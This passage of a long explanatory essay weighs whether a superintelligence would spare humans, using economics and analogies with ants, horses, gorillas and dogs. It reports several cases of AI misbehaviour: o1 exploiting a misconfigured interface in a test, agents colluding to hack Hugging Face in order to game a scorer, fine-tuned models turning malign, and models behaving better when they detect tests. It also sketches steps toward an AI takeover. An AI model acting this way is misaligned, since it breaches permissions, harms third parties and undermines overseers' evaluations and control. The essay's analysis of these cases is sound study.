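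*T* can be smaller than it looks, because even a very expensive war is fought once, and the winner can use the land for centuries. But if the war might destroy the land or the attacker, *T* may be large enough to prevent the attack even when *V* is zero. Nuclear weapons protect a country in this way whether or not anyone wants its exports. An AI that cared slightly about people would have another reason to spare them, unrelated to trade.

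Meeting the condition gives the stronger party a reason to keep the weaker party alive and working, but it does not guarantee the weaker party's freedom. Slave owners had the same reason to keep slaves alive. The stronger party could also take most of the land and leave the most useful workers enough to live on.

A market can produce a similar result without conquest. *On comparative advantage and AGI* stresses that comparative advantage determines who should do which task to produce the most, not what anyone earns. Around 20 per cent of people in Africa are undernourished today, so a market wage can be too low to live on. Suppose a machine could do an hour of human work for 5 cents. An employer who didn't care who did the work would have no reason to pay a person more than 5 cents an hour. A person would then earn 50 cents for ten hours of work, too little for an adequate diet almost anywhere.

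If computing power is scarce and has much more valuable uses, diverting a machine to work that people could do will be expensive, and wages can stay high. Noah Smith has used this argument to predict that people will keep their jobs, provided AI doesn't compete with them for the same scarce resources. If farmers had to outbid data centres for land and electricity, food prices would rise while wages fell. Companies can also keep building more computers, so a shortage that protects wages today may not last.

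Some people would still prefer to buy services such as sport, entertainment and companionship from other people, which could keep many humans employed. But this wouldn't raise *V* for a superintelligence that had no interest in those services, and it wouldn't stop the superintelligence from taking the land and buildings used to provide them.

### Horses after the car

A working horse produced value by pulling carts and ploughs. Keeping it alive took hay, a stable and land to grow feed. In the 1910s, growing this feed took up about a quarter of American cropland. *T* was close to zero because the owner already controlled these resources. Horses stayed as strong as before, but cars, lorries and tractors made pulling so cheap that *V* fell below *R* for most horses. They still had a comparative advantage in some jobs, but that didn't make their work worth the cost of keeping them.

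According to *On comparative advantage and AGI*, which cites Our World in Data, the number of horses has fallen by 40 per cent worldwide since 1890 and by 90 per cent in Europe. Yudkowsky likewise says that Ricardo's law of comparative advantage doesn't keep horses out of the glue factory once cars arrive.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* objects that horses never traded with their owners. They could not refuse to work or leave to live on their own, so Ricardo's theory did not apply to them. This corrects the economics but gives humans little comfort, because the theory would not apply to them either if a superintelligence could take what they had.

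The horses' fate was also milder than the glue factory suggests. In the United States, their number fell from roughly 20 million in 1912 to about 4.5 million in 1959, then recovered to more than six million. Many horses were slaughtered, but owners could also reduce their stock by not breeding replacements. A human population that shrank through fewer births would be very different from a massacre. Horse numbers recovered largely because people enjoy riding, which cars can't replace, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would enjoy humans in a similar way.

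Unlike the horses that cars replaced, humans can own property, vote, learn new trades and buy shares in the companies that replace them. Someone who loses their job can live on shares or a pension, so the comparison with horses is weakest where humans still control the law. Once a machine can ignore the law, people lose these protections unless they can enforce their rights some other way.

Tabarrok (2025), in *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, points out that fears of machines replacing human labour go back hundreds if not thousands of years. He opens with a warning from Ricardo, who came to think that machinery could be "injurious to the labouring class". The history of horses shows why a long run of false alarms isn't conclusive. American horse numbers rose for decades alongside the railways, because horses were still needed to carry goods to and from the station. In 1890, after sixty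 years of steam locomotives, horses had more work than ever. Their numbers fell when engines could do the remaining part of the job too. The history of horses and earlier machines can't settle whether AI will do the remaining part of human work, which is the point in dispute.

### A little sunlight

Kornetzke suggested that a superintelligence could find what it needs elsewhere in the solar system, a common claim among people who want AI development to go as fast as possible. Yudkowsky answered this claim in 2024 by working out how much solar energy a superintelligence would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight. He imagined a superintelligence surrounding the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of solar collectors that captures a star's whole output. It would have to leave a hole in the shell for Earth to receive normal sunlight.

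Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc of radius *r* at a distance *d*, so it intercepts a fraction π*r*² / 4π*d*² of the Sun's light, or *r*² / 4*d*². With a radius of 6.4 million metres and a distance of 150 billion metres, that is about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to spare this sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, for $77 of his $170 billion, which Arnault can afford but won't send you just because you ask.

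Selling Arnault a biscuit might not get you the $77 either. Yudkowsky notes that even if Arnault valued the biscuit at more than $77, he could buy one for less elsewhere. In the same way, humans could trade for their sunlight only by producing something the superintelligence valued more than what it could make from the same light. Whether it would trade depends on how *R* compares with *V* and *T*, not with everything else it owns, so it doesn't matter that Earth receives only a tiny share of the Sun's output.

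Readers objected that Arnault does give money away. By one estimate he has given around $100 million to charity, so someone who expected him to spare a little for other people would have been right. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only that a rich person won't spend even a small sum on a goal he has no interest in. If Arnault spent $77 on an expensive biscuit, he would do so much more because he wanted it than because he is rich. This is a fair defence of a narrow point, but it makes Arnault an odd example, because he clearly has some interest in people and the question is whether a superintelligence would have any.

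Another objection is that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, not to receive a gift. Most billionaires who would ignore a letter asking for money would not steal $77 from a stranger. This difference matters a great deal to people because they have laws and consciences. For a machine with neither, leaving a hole in the shell would mean giving up the same amount of sunlight, whether that counts as a gift to Earth or a refusal to steal from it.

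The calculation also assumes that the superintelligence wants all the sunlight. One that wanted only as much energy as a few power stations produce would have an *R* of zero for the rest. Yudkowsky answers that companies would not stop at such a machine. He says that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a single solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call the project a failure and build another. He also thinks that training a system to solve hard problems makes it persistent, and he gives an example from OpenAI's tests of its model o1. The model was supposed to steal a secret by breaking into some software, but the software had failed to start. o1 found a misconfigured control interface, started a new copy of the software and had it print the secret.

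The test shows that a system can be resourceful in pursuing an assigned goal. It does not show that the system would seek more resources after reaching the goal, and o1 stopped when it had the secret. Yudkowsky's better argument for the wider claim is based on the number of attempts. With many companies building many systems, only one system needs an open-ended goal, provided the others can't stop it. That is a large condition, and Tarsney's results about power also depended on it.

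The size of the solar system also proves little because a machine that wanted to keep people alive could do it on a fraction of Earth's sunlight, even if there were no other planets. Yudkowsky calculates that human bodies, at 100 watts each, use about 800 billion watts in total. That is roughly five millionths of the sunlight reaching Earth, though growing food by ordinary farming takes far more. If the machine didn't want to keep people alive, it would have no reason to leave the hole for sunlight, however small.

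### While AI still needs human work

Today, even an AI that cared nothing for humans would do better to cooperate with them. Computers depend on people to mine metals, make chips, run power stations and repair what breaks. An AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity, so human work is worth almost everything to it. It also cannot yet make much use of the land without people, and they could respond to an attack by switching off its computers. In the condition for trade, *V* and *T* are therefore high and *R* is low.

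As Grace points out, AI might become very powerful while people remain better at a range of odd jobs, which would give it reasons to hire them. But those jobs might support only a few people. If an AI needed ten million human technicians, trade would give it no reason to provide for the other eight billion people.

The danger to people depends on whether AI can replace their labour before it can coerce them. If machines take over most human work while people still control the governments and the power supply, the problem is low wages, and *On comparative advantage and AGI* suggests remedies such as a basic income paid from taxes or giving everyone a direct claim on AI profits. If an AI can coerce people before it can replace them, the danger is forced labour until it can. The AI would also have a reason to build robots to replace its human workers, because those workers might rebel.

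People could try to use their bargaining power early to demand a promise that the AI will protect them after it no longer needs them. But a promise from a party that expects to become much stronger gives little assurance if nobody will be able to enforce it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Yudkowsky cites the European settlement of the Americas as a case in which people's labour was not necessarily worth more than the land they lived on. Native Americans did trade furs and deerskins for the settlers' manufactured goods on a huge scale, and Massachusetts at one time accepted wampum, the shell beads they made, as legal currency. Early settlers needed Native Americans as suppliers and allies, but as the settlers' numbers grew, they wanted more land and could take it more easily. By the 1830s the Cherokee had a written constitution, farms, a newspaper and treaties with the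 United States, but the government forced them off their land in 1838, and thousands died.

An AI might keep its promise because it valued keeping promises. People would then be relying on its character, which is much harder to check than whether it still needs them to run the power stations.

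## Whether making the AI ourselves breaks the ant analogy

Ants did not make a dam engineer's mind, so they have no influence over what he cares about, but people do make AI systems. Developers choose what a system learns from, most of which is human writing. They reward some kinds of behaviour and discourage others, test the results, and decide which versions to release or abandon. This difference weakens the analogy most, because it bears on the premise that AI would be indifferent to people, which the anthill argument assumes without proof.

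### If ants had designed the engineer

One critic of the analogy imagines that ants had programmed human brains. The ants could have made us find them as lovable as puppies, and made hurting one feel like touching a hot stove. We might still kill ants when we had no other choice, but we would mostly leave them alone. If ants had designed Hawking's engineer, they would have set a high value for *w*, the weight he gives to their loss.

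Another reader answered that the gap between humans and ants is too wide for the design to matter. In this reader's view, if a colony spelled out a plea for mercy in English, people would be amazed for a few weeks and then carry on as before. But the critic imagined ants that had changed how people feel about them, which a plea would not do. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also counts against this answer, since it implies that a vastly superior mind could be devoted to ants as easily as indifferent to them.

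Matthew Barnett, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, gave a fuller version of the disanalogy in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform* in 2024. He expects AI systems to develop inside human society, where people will deliberately shape them to fill roles that humans fill now. He compares them with genetically engineered humans, who would presumably be cleverer than everyone else and better at persuasion and deceit, but would not necessarily try to overthrow the government. He expects both these humans and AIs to work largely within existing institutions.

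The comparison is a good answer to the claim that greater intelligence alone leads to revolt. It is weaker as evidence about AI, because genetically engineered humans would presumably keep most ordinary human emotions and social instincts, and whether AI systems will have anything similar is the point in dispute. Barnett's expectation also depends on how power is distributed. An AI that is one of many powerful parties has good reason to obey the law whatever it cares about, as Tarsney's results suggest, but an AI that could overpower all the others would not need to.

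Barnett also points out that GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, seemed ethical in conversation. He grants that the model might be lying about its motives, or might be predicting what a moral person would say without caring about morality.

### Making a system and controlling its goals

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, thinks developers have much less control over AI than the disanalogy suggests. On the podcast Clearer Thinking he said that AI systems are "grown rather than crafted", a bit like organisms, and that they do things nobody asked for. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and developers write a procedure that adjusts them a little at a time until the model's output scores well. Developers don't enter a goal into the finished system, and nobody can yet read its goals reliably from the numbers.

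Ants that had only this method could not directly make people love them. They could reward people for treating ants well and keep those who did so most consistently. Some of those people might love ants, while others might love only the reward. The ants could not tell them apart until circumstances changed and kindness no longer brought a reward.

Experiments from 2025 show how unpredictable the method can be. Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malign answers about 20 per cent of the time, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans, though nobody had trained it to say such things. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for flawed code for a class on computer security.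 The model had apparently learned something about the kind of character who would slip flawed code to a trusting user.

Researchers at OpenAI then found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a model of this type to good behaviour. This lends some support to Barnett's view, because it suggests that a model trained on human writing already contains some representation of decent conduct, so developers may not have to build one from nothing. Ants shaping a human brain would have had no such starting point. But if good behaviour is this easy to restore, it may also be easy to remove.

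In another 2025 study, OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, to train two models to follow written rules against covert behaviour. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. The models also became more likely to recognise that they were being tested, and they behaved better when they did. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from that awareness.

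### Agents that wanted to know how they were scored

When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI was testing them on cybersecurity tasks, some of which turned out to be impossible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from another non-profit, Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

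The agents seem to have attacked mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check whether they had obtained them honestly. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that when the investigation began, she believed the obvious explanation, that the agents wanted to steal the answers.

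This is a real case of harm without malice. The agents were working on a project and thought Hugging Face had something that would help, and nothing in the investigators' account suggests that they wanted to harm the company. They behaved rather like Musk's road builders even though people had built, trained and tested them. One reader of Cotra's essay doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description and suggested that the system was simply trying very hard to complete its task. That description is milder, but it is also what Hawking meant when he said that the risk was competence.

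Wijk and colleagues found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. A model can learn from human writing what humans consider acceptable, but learning this was not enough to make these agents act on it. At least one agent refused, calling the activity malicious. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong asked for that agent's name so that people could honour it.

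The agents also helped one another in ways nobody had asked for. Cotra reports that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, and that other agents pressed them to. Soares could cite this as a drive that developers never chose. It also suggests that training can accidentally produce something that functions like concern for others, although here the concern was for other AI agents, not people.

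These findings about motive are less certain than those about what happened. The investigators inferred motives largely from the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked, which may not reveal everything that drove their behaviour. There was also far too much material for three people to read, and Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes how heavily they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They did not notice the model lying, but were not confident that they would have caught it. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

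Cotra judges that the incident is more than halfway from the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. To get the rest of the way, she says, agents would still have to establish themselves secretly inside an AI company, recruit more capable models as the company built them, and gain control of its work while governments came to depend on its systems. Greenblatt (2026), in his own summary of the investigation, notes that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, since they were trying to fool the automated scorer.

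We can't infer from the incident how likely a superintelligence is to disregard human lives. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 is not the rate at which such systems go wrong, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and the investigators studied the ones that had used the main message board. The agents' task was to break into software, which may have made another break-in seem more acceptable than it would have in ordinary work. They also didn't have to choose between their score and someone's life. A more capable system might understand its makers' wishes better or might only be better at getting around them.

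People could respond when the agents misbehaved, which ants cannot do when an engineer misbehaves. OpenAI says it slowed some research and strengthened its security and monitoring. But developers choose which systems to keep partly by their test scores, which these agents were trying to manipulate. Developers also need to know what went wrong in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants outside researchers to be able to pursue after such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

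### Whether slight concern would be enough

Developers might fail to make an AI that loves people and still make one that cares about them a little. People have disagreed about whether this would save anyone ever since Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* set out why an AI with no concern for humans at all would kill them. Soares wrote the post partly in answer to Grace's essay on trading with ants.

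Soares answers the common suggestion that such an AI would mine asteroids instead by saying that it could also take the energy in living things, as long as it gained more energy than it spent collecting it. He adds that people, unlike ants, would have just built one superintelligence and could build another that might become a serious rival, so killing them could be easier than guarding against whatever they built next.

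The alignment researcher Paul Christiano responded with a guess that the AI would lose between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by letting people live. Most of that loss comes from delay. An AI expanding as fast as possible would wreck the conditions that humans need, and keeping Earth habitable might slow it down by about a month.

Christiano did not derive the figure, but a rough calculation gives a similar one. Because the universe is expanding, a spacecraft leaving today could never reach galaxies more than about 16.5 billion light-years away, and this limit shrinks by roughly one light-year every year. The volume within reach is proportional to the cube of that distance, so it shrinks each year by about 3 parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. An AI that waited a month would therefore lose about one part in 66 billion of everything it could ever reach.

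Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and one part in 66 billion would be less than $2,000. Most people would pay that much for goals they barely care about. Humanity spends far more on protecting wild animals and respecting gods that most people don't believe in. When sparing people takes so small a share of resources, even a tiny *w* can be enough to save them.

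Christiano expects some concern because humans are the only highly intelligent beings we have observed, and they care slightly about weaker creatures. That concern evolved without anyone aiming for it, whereas AI developers deliberately encourage kindness by training their systems on the writing of people who are often kind and rewarding the systems for seeming kind. He also expects an AI to have a messy collection of preferences, which makes it more likely that a little kindness is among them.

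He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent, well below the near-certainty he attributed to Soares and Yudkowsky. He thinks conflict is a more likely cause of death than indifference. AI systems fighting one another might need to seize resources within days, and sparing humans would then require more than a tiny sacrifice. A relatively weak AI might kill people because it had no safer way to defeat them. An AI might also want something incompatible with human survival, such as turning Earth in particular into a data centre.

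Soares answered that his post was only about an AI that doesn't care about people at all, and that many people had not yet accepted even that argument. He also thinks that making an AI care a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. There are many ways to care about a weaker creature's preferences, and few of them would give people a life they wanted. An AI might grant people's wishes and let them ruin themselves. It might also replace us with an improved imitation, just as humans who took over the care of a wild species might redesign its whole environment to end its suffering.

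Christiano thinks this makes kindness sound harder than it is. If people wanted to help creatures that could talk, and the creatures hated the proposed help, most people would try something else. They could learn that the creatures did not want to die without a complete theory of what the creatures would want on reflection. Soares said the exchange had moved him some way towards thinking that such an AI might keep humans and warp them to its own taste instead of killing them.

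Yudkowsky answers, in Christiano's summary, that human kindness came from a series of accidents. For example, our ancestors needed to trade favours but were not clever enough to track them exactly. Evolved aliens might have had similar accidents, but a system produced by machine learning almost certainly would not. Christiano objects that listing many separate causes makes kindness look less rare, because other minds will have causes of their own. He does find one argument for Yudkowsky's view convincing. Natural selection shaped human feelings while our ancestors were still fairly unintelligent, whereas developers keep training a system as it becomes smarter. If kindness often lowers the system's score in training, it will eventually disappear.

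Other writers object that an AI might care a little about people, but not enough to keep them alive. It might be willing to pay a dollar to save someone, but if machines were taking the Earth apart, keeping that person supplied with air and food would cost much more. An AI that picked up a trace of human kindness could also have picked up a trace of the human taste for power over others, and some people fear that combination more than death. Christiano had set spite aside as a separate question.

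The Hugging Face attack is poor evidence about whether AI systems would make a trivial sacrifice for people they had no other reason to help. The agents had an impossible task, and leaving the company alone would have meant giving up the one thing they were working for, which was a large sacrifice for them. Researchers would have to test AI systems in situations where the sacrifice is trivial.

Soares's worry about a second superintelligence also depends on how many resources an AI would need to stop people from building one without killing them. Carl Shulman, another researcher, thinks that an advanced AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every living human, using a modest amount of energy even compared with what people's bodies use. If he is right, a well-established AI would have little reason to kill people to prevent a rival, though an AI that had only just gained control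 might still have reason to do so.

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* called the dispute unresolved in September 2024 and asked for a summary of it. One reply argued that we could infer almost nothing from a "sliver of kindness" inherited from humans, since human characters range from Buddha to Stalin and a language model can imitate either. Christiano's estimate of how much an AI would sacrifice by being kind seems sound if the AI is secure and in no hurry. But his estimate of the chance that it would care at all is based on the only intelligent species we know of, so we can't check it against another.

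### Humans in the service of ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Oxford, removes the disanalogy by supposing that ants had been able to align humans with the ants' interests. He then asks what the ants could have requested. By alignment he means that humans do what ants would want by the ants' own concepts, not whatever humans think is good for ants. He explores the question through seven short memoirs by imaginary humans who serve ants.

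In one memoir, ants have made humans take deep satisfaction in killing anteaters. This works well until the humans begin to farm anteaters. Their farms cover much of the land, and the farmers release each anteater beside a colony so that they can enjoy spearing it at the last moment. Sometimes the anteater eats many ants first, which upsets the farmers. If the ants could understand this, they would think it worse than having no humans at all.

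Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a system earns its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The OpenAI agents that tried to fool their scorer were doing something similar. In Conitzer's example, the victims also could not have foreseen the problem. No ant has the concept of a farm, so an ant specifying what humans should enjoy could not have ruled out anteater farms, or understood the mistake afterwards. Writers on AI usually choose examples that look obvious in hindsight, like a machine told to make paperclips that turns everything into paperclips.

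The natural precaution is to limit what humans may do. Humans face different limits in four of the memoirs, and in each one a disease strikes the colonies. In three of the four, the humans know that the disease is a fungus.

| What the humans may do | What happens when the disease comes |
|---|---|
| Perform tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and killing anteaters | They have no theory of disease, don't know what to do and carry on with their tasks |
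| Study the world in their spare time, but serve the ants only in the old ways | They soon identify the fungus and do nothing about it |
| Study freely, but help only by telling the ants what they learn | They can report where food is, but they can't explain infection |
| Study freely and act, but only in ways that ants can recognise | They lead infected ants away, but may not use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse |

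These limits resemble real proposals. Developers already train AI systems on demonstrations of what people do, which might produce a servant that sticks to familiar actions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI" that would answer questions without acting in the world. Conitzer assumes that each approach works exactly as intended, but objects that the limits that prevent anteater farms also prevent the antifungal.

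In another memoir, humans have nearly complete freedom, but the anthill is sacred and they may not move or alter it. They fill Mars with laboratories and spread through the galaxy, all to protect ants that don't know what a planet is. The ants are safe, but they can never settle anywhere else, even if they would like to and would need only slightly different anthills.

In the last memoir, humans try to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences gave up asking the ants directly long ago and now studies their behaviour. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop quickly. A lowly engineer builds the spaceships, knowing that the Council was divided.

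Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer. An ant that could understand relativity would no longer be much like an ant, and we might learn little from its wishes about what ordinary ants want. If the Council gave up on interpreting the ants' wishes and simply maximised their pleasure minus their pain, it would be acting on its own opinion of what is good for ants, which is not what people usually mean by alignment.

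Conitzer concludes that many current approaches to alignment do not seem adequate for an AI that is to us as we are to ants, and that a better approach would have to deal with some of the hardest problems in philosophy. One is whether there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligence might discover them, and leaving decisions to it would then be safer. He warns that people might dislike what it discovered, for example that the right thing to do is to let humanity die out gradually and fill the universe with a society of lizards.

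Conitzer does not claim that the memoirs cover every form of alignment, and says he would be very interested in a form that avoided all of their problems. He acknowledges leaving out the possibility that people will enhance their own minds or merge with machines. He accepts that humans and ants both evolved while AI is something we create, but thinks this doesn't matter for his purpose because he is asking what success would look like, not how to achieve it. He also allows that some outcomes may be good enough to settle for, as long as people acknowledge what they are giving up.

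Conitzer's conclusion applies only if the gap is as wide as the one between humans and ants. An AI could be smarter than everyone and still work with ideas that people could follow with enough study and help. Conitzer finds this hard to believe, and cites quantum physics, which people still struggle to grasp intuitively after a century. He gives more weight to the possibility that an AI could be dangerous because it was much faster than humans or much better at engineering, even though it understood some things less well than they do. For such systems, the methods he criticises could be what developers need.

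The ants in the memoirs are also worse off than people would be, because people can consent to help without knowing how it works. A patient can agree to take an antifungal drug if she understands that the infection may kill her and that the drug may save her. A superintelligence could likewise ask people whether they wanted to survive a disease, and they could permit it to act in ways they did not understand. Asking would help much less if it offered them a new way of living that no human idea described, and they would then be in the same position as the ants on the spaceship.

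## Gorillas, dogs and owls in place of ants

Ants share no recent ancestor with us, can't talk to us, and mostly live quite well on land that people use. Gorillas, dogs and babies differ from ants in at least one of these ways, and people who use them in analogies instead reach different conclusions about AI.

### The gorilla problem

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the term "gorilla problem" for the position of a species that has produced something more intelligent than itself. The ancestors of modern gorillas also gave rise to humans, and in a passage quoted by the NZ Herald, Russell writes that gorillas now have "essentially no future" beyond what humans allow them.

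*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), a later essay, makes the same argument without gorillas. Intelligence gives humans power over other species, so if we build systems with superhuman intelligence, we will have to keep power, forever, over entities more powerful than ourselves. By power Russell means the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. The gorilla problem is therefore about who decides what happens to gorillas, and they would still have it if they were thriving, because people could change their minds.

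In *Facing ai extinction*, Krueger makes the stronger claim that AI could take what we need to survive, just as human cognition allowed us to outcompete other species for resources, "leading to many extinctions". Humans have not driven any great ape species extinct in modern times, but all seven non-human species are endangered or critically endangered. Roughly 300,000 western gorillas and perhaps 170,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees are left, compared with more than eight billion humans. The number of orangutans on Borneo fell from an estimated 288,000 in 1973 to about 105,000 in 2016, largely because people hunted them and cleared their forests for timber and oil palm.

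Campanella (2024) attributes human dominance to bigger brains. Brain size can't be the whole explanation, since an elephant's brain weighs about three times as much as ours. People with brains like ours also lived for some 300,000 years before they put gorillas in danger. For most of that time they numbered at most a few million. They became a danger after many generations had accumulated knowledge, and they had farms, guns and chainsaws. This weakens the argument that a clever machine would be powerful, but perhaps not by much. An AI system learns from the accumulated writing of humanity before anyone uses it, and its owner can run many copies at once.

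Eastern gorillas show that the gap in intelligence doesn't determine what happens to the weaker party, since humans are equally far ahead of two populations that have fared differently. The number of mountain gorillas in the Virunga mountains rose from about 250 in 1981 to about 600 in 2016. Guards patrol their parks, vets treat sick animals, and tourists in Rwanda pay $1,500 for an hour with them. Grauer's gorillas, which belong to the same species and live nearby in the Democratic Republic of Congo, fell from about 17,000 in the mid-1990s to an estimated 6,800 as war brought guns into the forest and miners hunted for meat.

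Russell has also used chimpanzees to argue that we might not recognise the danger. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he says chimpanzees couldn't understand how humans might make them extinct, because they can't comprehend things like nuclear weapons. His point holds better for the causes of a threat than for the threat itself. In practice, hunters' snares are a much greater danger to chimpanzees, and some chimpanzees at Bossou in Guinea have learned to disarm them. But they don't know about the demand for meat that leads people to set snares, so they can't do anything about it.

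### Owlets, chimpanzees and golden retrievers

The sparrows in the fable that opens Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* plan to find an owl, whereas the ancestors of gorillas did not plan to produce humans. The sparrows want the owl to help build their nests, look after their young and old, and watch for the neighbourhood cat. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, asks whether they should learn to tame owls first. The others reply that finding an owl egg is hard enough, and set off to look for one. Bostrom leaves the ending open, with the few who stay behind discovering that taming is difficult to study without an owl.

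The fable is frightening because owls eat small birds. We don't know that AI systems have any comparable appetite, so the story isn't evidence that they will turn on us. It is a better argument for learning to control AI before building it. If the sparrows could not undo a mistake with an adult owl, they should learn to tame one before they hatch it. Unlike the sparrows who stayed behind, who had no owl to practise on, AI developers can practise on today's systems, though methods that work on these may fail on more capable ones.

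Some small birds do raise the young of a much larger species. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest pushes the other eggs out and makes a begging call that sounds like a whole brood, so the warblers bring it more food. This resembles reward hacking, but natural selection favoured cuckoos that exploited their hosts, whereas AI developers try to select against exploitation.

In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that makes a podcast about global problems, Cotra passed on a comparison with raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. However charming the animal is and however well you raise it, "it could just tear off your face when it's an adult". She mentioned chimpanzees that had lived in people's homes for years before killing the person who was like a parent to them. In the best-known attack, in 2009, a chimpanzee named Travis mauled his owner's friend Charla Nash, who survived.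 Travis had lived with a Connecticut family since he was a few days old. By contrast, a lion that two men had raised as a cub in London in 1969 ran up and embraced them when they visited him in Kenya after his release.

Barnett asked why Cotra had chosen a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been "equally valid". He agreed that the chimpanzee analogy shows an AI could be misaligned despite a good upbringing. But he saw no reason to think it was better than the retriever analogy for judging whether this was likely.

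One reply was that retrievers are the less representative choice, because people have domesticated only a tiny fraction of the world's species, and each took a long time. Barnett answered that training selects AI systems for good behaviour, whereas nobody breeds chimpanzees for it, so developers are not starting with the equivalent of a random wild animal.

Cotra's own account of training gives Barnett some support. In the same interview, she said that making an AI system feels "much more like breeding or raising" an animal than like designing Google Maps. Raising a chimpanzee doesn't change its genes, but breeding can produce a different kind of animal, as an experiment on silver foxes in Siberia showed. Starting in 1959, researchers bred only the tamest foxes in each generation. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups were eager for human contact, whimpering for attention and licking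 the researchers. After 30 to 35 generations, the share was 70 to 80 per cent.

AI training changes the numbers that make up the system, so it alters the system more deeply than a kind home alters a wild animal. But developers usually train a model on a vast amount of text first, then use far less training to shape how it behaves. If the second stage leaves most of what the model learned in the first intact, that stage may be more like raising a wild animal than breeding a tame one.

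The foxes also didn't know that anyone was selecting them, whereas an AI system may know, and the models that OpenAI and Apollo Research studied behaved better when they recognised a test. A badly behaved fox also never threatened the whole experiment. During the thousands of years it took to make dogs safe, breeders could get rid of any dog that bit them, but developers might not be able to get rid of a system more powerful than they are.

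### The grizzly bear

In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith (2024) says the most succinct case for worrying about AI is that advanced AI systems would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and "that's scary". He says the argument is far from airtight.

His bear example comes from Werner Herzog's documentary *Grizzly Man*, about the environmental activist Timothy Treadwell. Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzlies in Alaska, petting them and talking to them, and refused to protect his camp with an electric fence. In 2003 a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend. Herzog finds no kinship in the faces of the bears Treadwell filmed, only "a half-bored interest in food".

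Carlsmith uses the story to warn against assuming that another creature returns our affection. He doesn't expect AI systems to be like Herzog's bears in other respects. The bears couldn't understand Treadwell, but a superintelligence might understand people better than they understand themselves. It could also have reasons to seem more human than it was, and so might encourage the mistake that Treadwell made on his own.

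Carlsmith also doesn't want fear to be our only response. He admires Craig Foster, a filmmaker who befriended a wild octopus by letting her approach him, though he acknowledges that Foster had little to fear from her. He thinks bears and some AIs may deserve moral concern even if they are dangerous.

Treadwell's death is a better analogy for an accident with an AI than for a takeover. The bear was far stronger than he was, but its species depended on people for its survival. Rangers recovering the bodies shot two bears, and by the 1970s people had killed most of the grizzlies in the United States outside Alaska, reducing their number from about 50,000 in 1800 to fewer than 1,000.

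Russell's current description of AI systems makes all these animals look like poor analogies. In Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, he says that since about 2020 developers have in effect been producing "imitation humans". The systems' training data comes from people who want to stay alive, get rich and gain power, so he thinks the systems will probably want the same things. If he is right, the closest analogy is an ambitious person. But the people who wrote the data also loved their children and felt guilty about lying, and Russell's argument gives no reason to expect a system to pick up only their ambition.

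### Dogs, bees and babies

The dog can also stand for humans instead of the AI. Musk told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson in 2015 that a superintelligence might keep us like pet Labradors if we were lucky. Dogs far outnumber wolves, their closest wild relatives, by at least 700 million to perhaps 250,000. But owners decide where a pet lives, whether it breeds and often when it dies. Breeders have given bulldogs such flat faces that many struggle to breathe. Humans kept like this would avoid extinction, but most people would fight to prevent such a future.

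Some people who doubt that AI will be catastrophic prefer an analogy with bees. They imagine intelligent bees in 10,000 BC worrying that humans would one day destroy them. Bees that understood pollination could have foreseen that humans would want to keep them alive. Similarly, a superintelligence might find humans useful, or keep them in case they became useful later.

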